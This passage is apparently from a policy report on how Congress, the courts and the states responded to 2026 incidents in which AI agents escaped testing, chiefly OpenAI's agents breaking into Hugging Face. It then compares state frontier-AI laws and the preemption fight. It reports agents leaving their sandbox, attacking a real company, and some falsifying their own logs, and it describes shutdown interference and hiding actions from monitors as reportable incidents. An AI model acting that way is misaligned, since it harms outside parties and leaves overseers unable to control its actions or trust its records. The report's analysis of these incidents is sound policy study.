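The Hugging Face break-in is the stronger candidate for a focusing event because it had an identifiable culprit. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a swarm of AI agents had broken in, and OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In the British test, the blame fell partly on Anthropic's model and partly on the government staff who had switched off its safeguards.

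Neither incident produced a victim the public could picture. In that respect they resemble Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*, since specialists were far more alarmed than the visible damage would suggest. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". But OpenAI could not argue, as the nuclear industry could, that its backup systems had worked, because its agents had reached another company's computers.

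The incidents also quickly stopped being rare. On July 30, between the other two disclosures, Anthropic said that its models had compromised real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. By October 2, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) was describing such hacks as "seemingly routine". Repeated incidents could increase pressure for change or make people pay less attention.

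### A kill switch and a set of standards

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a company to restrict a system or turn it off. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

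The reportable incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or engaging in any unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. California's SB 53 sets higher thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the second condition would exempt a new model in the year of its release, when its dangers are least familiar. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

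More surprisingly, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test, and the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill has no rule for when a test that has gone wrong no longer counts as testing.

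In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If the bill expires in January, he will be well placed to reintroduce it.

On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for organizations that use AI agents. The standards would cover how to inventory agents and keep tamper-proof logs of what they do. Compliance would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to comply.

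Tamper-proof logs address a problem that the July investigation found. But the bill is mainly about a bank or a hospital losing track of the agents on its own network, which is a different problem from a developer losing control of agents in a test. Several security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, support the bill, and new security standards would presumably bring them customers.

### A resignation with more effect than a hack?

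In the week of September 7, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were soon negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

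Coxon's resignation harmed nobody, so Birkland's definition of a focusing event would exclude it unless a warning counts as revealing a possible harm. Kingdon's looser idea of a focusing event, which includes symbols, fits it better. Senators could also name Coxon and repeat the warning in a sentence, but they would need much longer to explain why 700 agents had attacked a website to learn about a scoring system.

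The claim about motive needs some caution because it comes from anonymous people close to the negotiations, who may have wanted to make the bill seem urgent. By then, the senators had also had seven weeks to think about the break-in.

### Who is liable when nobody meant to hack?

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the break-in. His letter, which became public on September 10, asked 16 questions and called the company's conduct "reckless". Hawley held a hearing on September 30. He said Altman had declined to attend, while OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

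Much of the hearing was about a gap in the law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that any of the long reports on the break-in would read like a criminal indictment if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring such a case under current law.

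Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed, arguing that only the first company this happened to could plausibly say it didn't know its agents could behave this way. Each new disclosure strengthens this argument, but a criminal court may require evidence that a company intended the behavior, not just that it knew the behavior was possible.

On October 1, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to close the gap. The bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), says an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly, and a developer for failing to take reasonable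 precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The "should have known" standard would make it much easier to hold a developer responsible. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents involved in the July break-in, so either rule could apply to a similar future break-in. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill couldn't make the July break-in a crime.

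Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed on October 7 with the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hugging Face is an example of a third party, because OpenAI's agents harmed it and the two companies had no contract covering the test.

Hawley lacked his party's support, and most other Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

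### Three lawsuits

On September 29, before Congress had settled the question of intent, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the break-in. The group alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer-access law and wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). It isn't asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious.

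Such an order would give OpenAI a stronger reason to keep its tests contained. Hacking is already illegal, but a company that violates a court order also risks being held in contempt.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026). Foreseeability is easier to prove than intent, and OpenAI's disclosures could help the state by showing how often its agents behaved this way. They could also hurt the state's case, because most of them came after July and so provide little evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen before then.

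In a third, much broader suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12 to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Those warnings predate the break-in by years, so this suit is weaker evidence than the other two that the incidents changed anything.

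### New bills and old ones

The Hugging Face break-in almost certainly didn't inspire the text of the AI Kill Switch Act, though it may have determined when the sponsors introduced it. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, and *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) linked the two. The earlier drafting date would also explain why the bill excludes incidents in tests, even though the incident associated with it was a failed test.

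| Bill | What existed before the break-in became public | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A full draft, dated July 13 | Doubtful, because the attack began in a test |
| Senator Mark Warner's AI agent bill | A full draft, published June 29 | Doubtful, because it mainly concerns agents that act for consumers |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | The bill itself, from 2025 | Partly, through federal testing of advanced models |
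| Stop Rogue AI Act | No obvious predecessor | Only indirectly, through standards for users of agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | A broader liability bill from 2025 | Probably, if it had been in force |

A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is older than the incidents but can easily look like a reaction to them. In September, Sabin mentioned it alongside the Kill Switch Act as part of a growing effort to make AI agents secure. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) dates the draft to June 29 and lists competition and consumer choice among its aims. According to the summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the draft proposes a federal registry of trusted agents. The registry would help a shopper choose an agent to book flights, but it has little to do with agents that escape from a laboratory.

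Hawley's bills also predated the incidents. In 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the risk of an "adverse AI incident", a term the bill's U.S. Senate text already defined. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in mid-September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley had also introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let people sue over harm from AI systems as they would over a defective product. That year, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) complained that a growing number of Republicans were echoing Democrats' warnings about AI.

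The clearest new idea in these bills is criminal and civil liability for hacking that no human intended. Few legislators had reason to propose this before AI agents had carried out such hacks. The bills' other provisions fit Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, who develop proposals in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to.

The timing is also more likely to be a coincidence than it seems. Le and colleagues counted 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, or roughly one a week, so some AI bill would probably have appeared within a few days of the announcement anyway. A bill whose contents match the incident is better evidence of influence, and the AI Agent Accountability Act matches more closely than the Kill Switch Act does.

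### Opinion was already favorable

Most Americans wanted AI regulation well before July 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults favored rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Large majorities for regulation in an August 2026 poll would therefore not be evidence that the break-in had persuaded anyone.

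Support this high leaves little room for an incident to increase it. An incident might instead make people care more about an opinion they already hold, as the Cambridge Analytica article did in the experiment by Culpepper and colleagues. To detect this, a pollster would need to have asked people how much AI mattered to their vote both before July 16 and soon after July 21. Even then, the upward trend since 2021 would account for some of the difference.

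Attention in Washington doesn't closely follow the break-in either. On September 3, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Sabin wrote that Washington had been slow to respond. Less than two weeks later, Solender's headline was about "AI panic". In between, Coxon resigned, and OpenAI began urging members of Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. Congress is usually away for most of August, so the surge in September could be a delayed reaction to the break-in. It could also be a reaction to Coxon's resignation, or partly a response to lobbying by OpenAI, which was responsible for the break-in.

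OpenAI's lobbying is unusual compared with how companies lobbied after earlier accidents. Oil companies avoided mentioning the *Exxon Valdez* in Congress, whereas OpenAI told Congress to "act now".

### What had become law by December

By December 5, 2026, Congress had enacted none of these bills. In September, California enacted two laws on independent checks of AI, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before the incidents. The most concrete federal result was a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed, under the White House commitments of September 29, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

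Five months is too soon to say the break-in failed as a focusing event, because Birkland's usual two-year window runs until July 2028. Even the Take It Down Act, which had many more advantages, took 11 months from introduction to enactment. The break-in did lead to a hearing, and it gave the sponsors of several older bills a vivid example.

### What incident data leave out

The number of disclosed incidents rose sharply in the summer of 2026 after companies and testers started looking for them, so agents may not have become any more dangerous. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. UK AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts from its past tests. Searches like these can turn up incidents that happened months earlier, so disclosures could jump in August even if agents had behaved the same way all year.

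Anthropic's scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't have many similar incidents still undetected, but how strong the evidence is depends on how well Claude judges transcripts of other Claude models.

Press coverage can also inflate the count, as Abraham and colleagues warned. After July, a journalist had good reason to write about an agent entering the wrong website. A year earlier, the same event might have appeared only in a technical document, if at all.

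Some events never become public. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, raised this at the September hearing, and Ohm said that current law doesn't require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their frontier models. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. Its clause on models that deceive their developers might have required a report on the July break-in, because of the falsified records, but that report would go to a state office, not to the public. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't help outsiders much, because it exempts nonpublic information in companies' reports from federal, state and local public-records laws.

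A company may influence what the public learns about even a well-documented incident. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information, although the investigators say they had a way to flag any important removal. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions in editing the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

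METR has since called for independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to investigation after severe incidents. Aviation already works this way, and investigators with compulsory access would not need to keep the company happy.

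The AI agents themselves are a less familiar source of error in incident counts. Some of the agents in July altered their own logs, and a researcher who counts incidents from transcripts has to trust that the transcripts are accurate.

Late disclosure can also make events appear out of order. The Hugging Face break-in became public within days, but the earlier incidents in OpenAI's training were not disclosed until August. Those incidents happened before the Kill Switch Act but would come after it in a list ordered by disclosure date.

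## How much do the states' AI laws differ?

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so mainly state law applies when a developer loses control of a model. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical frontier AI laws. Other state AI laws vary more, though their number depends heavily on what one counts.

### Counting the patchwork

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2026 | More than 1,500 |
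| AI bills that they introduced in 2025 | More than 1,000 |
| AI laws that states passed in 2024 | 107, in 41 states |
| AI laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 | More than 100 |
| Bills from 2025 that Dean Ball, then a White House official, considered substantive regulation | A few dozen |
| States that have passed a law on frontier developers | 3 |
| States where such a law was in force on December 5, 2026 | 1 |

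Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of bills. That is a fair measure of how much legislation a company's lobbyists have to track, but not of how often the company has to change its products, because most bills never become law.

Even the counts of state AI laws differ. The UC Davis total of 175 laws in six years is hard to reconcile with another count of 107 in 2024 alone, so the trackers must be using very different definitions of an AI law.

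Many of the laws regulate few or no companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins break down the 2024 total using figures from New York University's Center on Tech Policy. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 created programs to fund research. Only Colorado placed significant requirements on AI development in general.

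### Colorado, the outlier

Suppose a Denver hospital uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants, and the software marks down older ones. Under ordinary discrimination law, a rejected applicant sues after the harm, and usually sues the hospital. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also imposed duties on the vendor that applied before the software ranked anyone.

The act applied to AI used in "consequential" decisions, including those about jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers would have to document their systems and assess the risk of bias. They could also be liable if they failed to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

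The act grew out of a multistate working group on AI, and Fu and Phillips-Robins mention no accident that prompted it. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite doubts about how much it covered, and in August 2025 he called a special session to amend it. Legislators couldn't agree on changes, so they postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think a single outlier justifies preemption only if its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. They accept that some criticisms of Colorado's act are reasonable, but as of September 2025 no other state had copied it in full. A lawyer who specializes in state AI laws expected it to spread, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. If he is right, the case for a national rule on the decisions Colorado's act covers will be much stronger.

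### A veto, then a template

The frontier laws began with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law. It would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, pay for annual outside audits, and keep the ability to shut their models down.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Governor Newsom to veto it, partly because they considered the risks hypothetical. He vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

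Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks what they say (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). In July 2025, Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the report (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

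An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the version Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 did not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a similar shift from liability to transparency in several states and attributes it partly to the fight over SB 1047.

No accident seems to have prompted SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with a list of reasons for the law, which includes the experts' report and testimony from hearings but no incident. The list describes catastrophic risks as something AI "could" pose.

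New York's RAISE Act came next. The legislature passed its own version in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of it with California's language. Legislators largely agreed but held out for faster reporting, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). As a result, New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois followed in early July 2026. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Hugging Face announced the break-in more than a week later, so all three states had acted before the best-known frontier accident became public. The states moved before Congress, as the common account of AI politics says, but in response to forecasts and each other's bills.

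### The three laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, except universities doing academic research | The same |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a summary of each audit |
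| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Reportable incidents | Four situations | The same four | The same four |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the developer knows or reasonably believes an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
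| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | More of the law, but the standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessments and audits |

The biggest difference is the Illinois audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it is substantially complying with the act.

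According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, California and New York will accept a federal substitute for incident reporting alone, but Illinois won't (last row of the table). If Congress passed a reporting rule without an audit requirement, a developer could use it to satisfy California and New York but would still owe Illinois a separate report.

None of these laws specifies how safe a developer's models must be. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. Each company sets its own policy on these subjects and must then follow it, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments to keep. If a company promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons and skips one, California's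 attorney general can seek a penalty.

This arrangement suits a technology that changes quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But the penalties are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

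The computing threshold is a weakness in all three laws. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) makes a similar point about legal definitions of frontier AI.

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

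Only California's law was in force in July 2026, so OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to New York or Illinois. California required a report only if the break-in fit one of the four situations listed in its law.

Three of those require actual harm, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The remaining situation, a model deceiving its developer, applies only if several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's announcement. The table below adds what investigators found later.

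| Condition | Reason to think it was met | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | Agents escaped their isolated environment, and some falsified records | Escaping isn't necessarily deceiving, and the falsifications were small |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | The test did encourage agents to break into systems |
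| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction | The harm was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe |

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to satisfy and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report. KQED went further and said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because SB 53 excludes only a test designed to elicit the deception itself.

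The state also thought no report was due. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But he spoke before the outside investigators published their findings on falsified records, and those findings strengthen the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI.

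If the break-in had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21, so these are the latest possible dates:

| State | Was its law in force? | Deadline if the incident had qualified and the law applied |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | August 5 |
| New York | No | July 24 |
| Illinois | No | July 24 |

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's blog post contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs.

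If the same thing happened in January 2027, all three laws would apply, but probably none would require a report, because New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident. The shared definition makes compliance easier, but a state with a broader one might require a report.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, and this is one of the clearest cases in which the incident influenced the content of a policy proposal as well as its timing.

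Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. An annual audit could easily have missed a faulty test that ran for only a few weeks. But the vetoed bill would have given auditors a right to look inside companies, while the investigators who studied the July attack could do so only on OpenAI's terms.

California eventually turned to an older, more general law, suing OpenAI in November under the state's ban on unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. If that is true, California learned of many more failures through a general investigation than through its reporting law.

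### What California added after the break-in

On September 9, 2026, Newsom announced that he had signed two more AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. LaCasse summarizes their contents:

- SB 813 has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a deadline of January 1, 2028.
- AB 1405 has the same agency set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Firms that aren't on it may not offer, sell or carry out the audits that the law covers.

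Both bills dated from early 2025, but the summer's incidents may have helped them pass. California had dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 only a year earlier, and legislators held their hearing on the break-in shortly before the session ended. But Illinois had enacted mandatory audits before the break-in became public, so states were already moving toward audits. The deadlines, one more than a year away and the other more than two, also don't look like an emergency response. Comparing each legislator's votes before and after July would better test whether the incidents mattered.

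Newsom's next proposal is better evidence that the incidents mattered. On November 18 he called for emergency power to shut down AI systems, minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with audits and a shutdown requirement. AI had also become much more capable since then, so the incidents may not be the only reason he changed his mind. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably make the decision.

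### Conflicting duties and repeated ones

The three frontier laws mostly impose the same requirements, which is much less burdensome for a developer than conflicting requirements would be. A developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by sending one report to three offices within 72 hours, and it can publish one safety framework for all three states. Illinois also requires an audit, but neither the California nor the New York law forbids one.

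California's registry could eventually make it harder for some developers to find an auditor. If it covers the audits that Illinois requires, a San Francisco developer will need an auditor who satisfies both states. Few firms are qualified already, and this would leave even fewer to choose from, though the developer could still obey both laws.

States could reduce the repetition without help from Congress. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If they also agreed to accept each other's forms, a developer could file once. However, some state laws restrict what officials can share about a company's internal use of its models.

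Laws on how businesses use AI differ more. FREOPP, a free-market think tank, complains in *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State* that states define AI, chatbots and frontier models differently and attach different penalties. A company that sells hiring software in Colorado and Texas, for example, can't assume that paperwork written for one state will satisfy the other. But Colorado's act came from a multistate group, and the three frontier laws share their main definitions, so FREOPP overstates its case when it says that the states didn't consult one another and that no two use the same definitions.

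The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The conservative research group reviewed state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus around aims such as transparency, safety and accountability. It rejects the claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that there are "50 states going in 50 different directions". But states that share an aim can still impose different duties. For example, two states that both want transparency can require notices with different wording, at different times and from different companies.

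### How much does compliance cost?

There is little evidence on compliance costs. The New York and Illinois frontier laws don't take effect until January 2027, so nobody can yet have measured what it costs to comply with both of them and California's SB 53. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and in August the chair of California's Assembly privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

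There is reason to expect the laws to cost frontier developers little. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected it to be ruinous. Their support is weaker evidence about smaller rivals, who might find the same duties harder to afford. But rivals below the revenue threshold avoid the heaviest duties. They still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses.

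Trade groups opposed the Illinois bill anyway, warning about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work. The complaint about standards has some merit. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditing frontier models is so new that few such standards can exist, so the first audits may be expensive or not very demanding.

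The case that the patchwork is a real problem is strongest for businesses that use AI in hiring, lending or health care. They face laws with different scopes and definitions, many of them are too small to employ specialist lawyers, and Colorado shows how far one state can depart from the rest. For frontier developers, the case depends mostly on future state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, and that description becomes more accurate as more states add their own requirements.

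The best counterargument is that states have so far coordinated on frontier AI voluntarily. CSIS finds the same emphasis on published safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard. A developer that did so would pay mainly for one demanding set of procedures, and only a little more for each state.

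This coordination is voluntary and could break down. New York and Illinois don't have to adopt any changes that come out of California's yearly review of its definitions. If California lowered its computing threshold and the others kept theirs, a model could count as frontier AI in California but not in the other two states. Newsom's November plan could divide the states further. Companies can use one safety framework for all three states only while they decide what goes into it. If California set minimum standards and Illinois later chose different ones, developers could for the first time face frontier laws that set different rules for making a model safe.

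## Did accidents drive the fight over federal preemption?

Companies and their allies in Congress were trying to override state AI laws more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents of 2026 can't have started the fight over preemption. They could still have changed what the bills contained or their chances of passing.

### A ban with no rule behind it

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) calls the ban unprecedented because it covered nearly all laws aimed at AI without replacing them. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from stepping in to regulate rates, routes and services, but left state laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning in force.

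Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But everything in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so senators made the ban a condition of new broadband grants. They also shortened the ban to five years, called it a "temporary pause" and exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but a law about chatbots would have been at risk.

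Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated exceptions with Ted Cruz, then decided the exceptions didn't protect children and artists well enough and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1, 2025.

That vote understates support for preemption. The deal had already collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove the ban so that the rest of the budget bill could go ahead.

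### The sports betting case

Courts might also have struck down the moratorium. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but it couldn't order states not to legalize it. Under that ruling, a preemption clause is valid only if it regulates private companies or people. The House moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws without setting any rule for AI companies.

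Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably reply that the 1978 airline law also reads like an order to states, and that the Supreme Court accepted it in *Murphy* because in substance it gave airlines a right to set fares without state interference. A moratorium could likewise give AI companies a right to operate without AI-specific state rules. Congress has also preempted states without providing a federal substitute, as in 1998, when it barred them from imposing new taxes on internet access and created no federal tax.

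The comparison with airlines is imperfect because the Court described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and the moratorium contained no such constraints for AI. But Congress could probably solve most of the problem by writing the clause as a right for companies. This change was less necessary in the Senate's version, because a state could have refused the money and kept its laws.

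### From the defense bill to an executive order

On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. They had not published the text when Bullock wrote four days later, and Congress passed the bill without preemption.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to fight state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money from a federal broadband program that wasn't used for building networks.

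The order directed White House officials to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety rules.

An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, while an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. A federal agency can preempt state law by issuing a regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject, and Congress has given no agency general power over AI models. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument days after the order.

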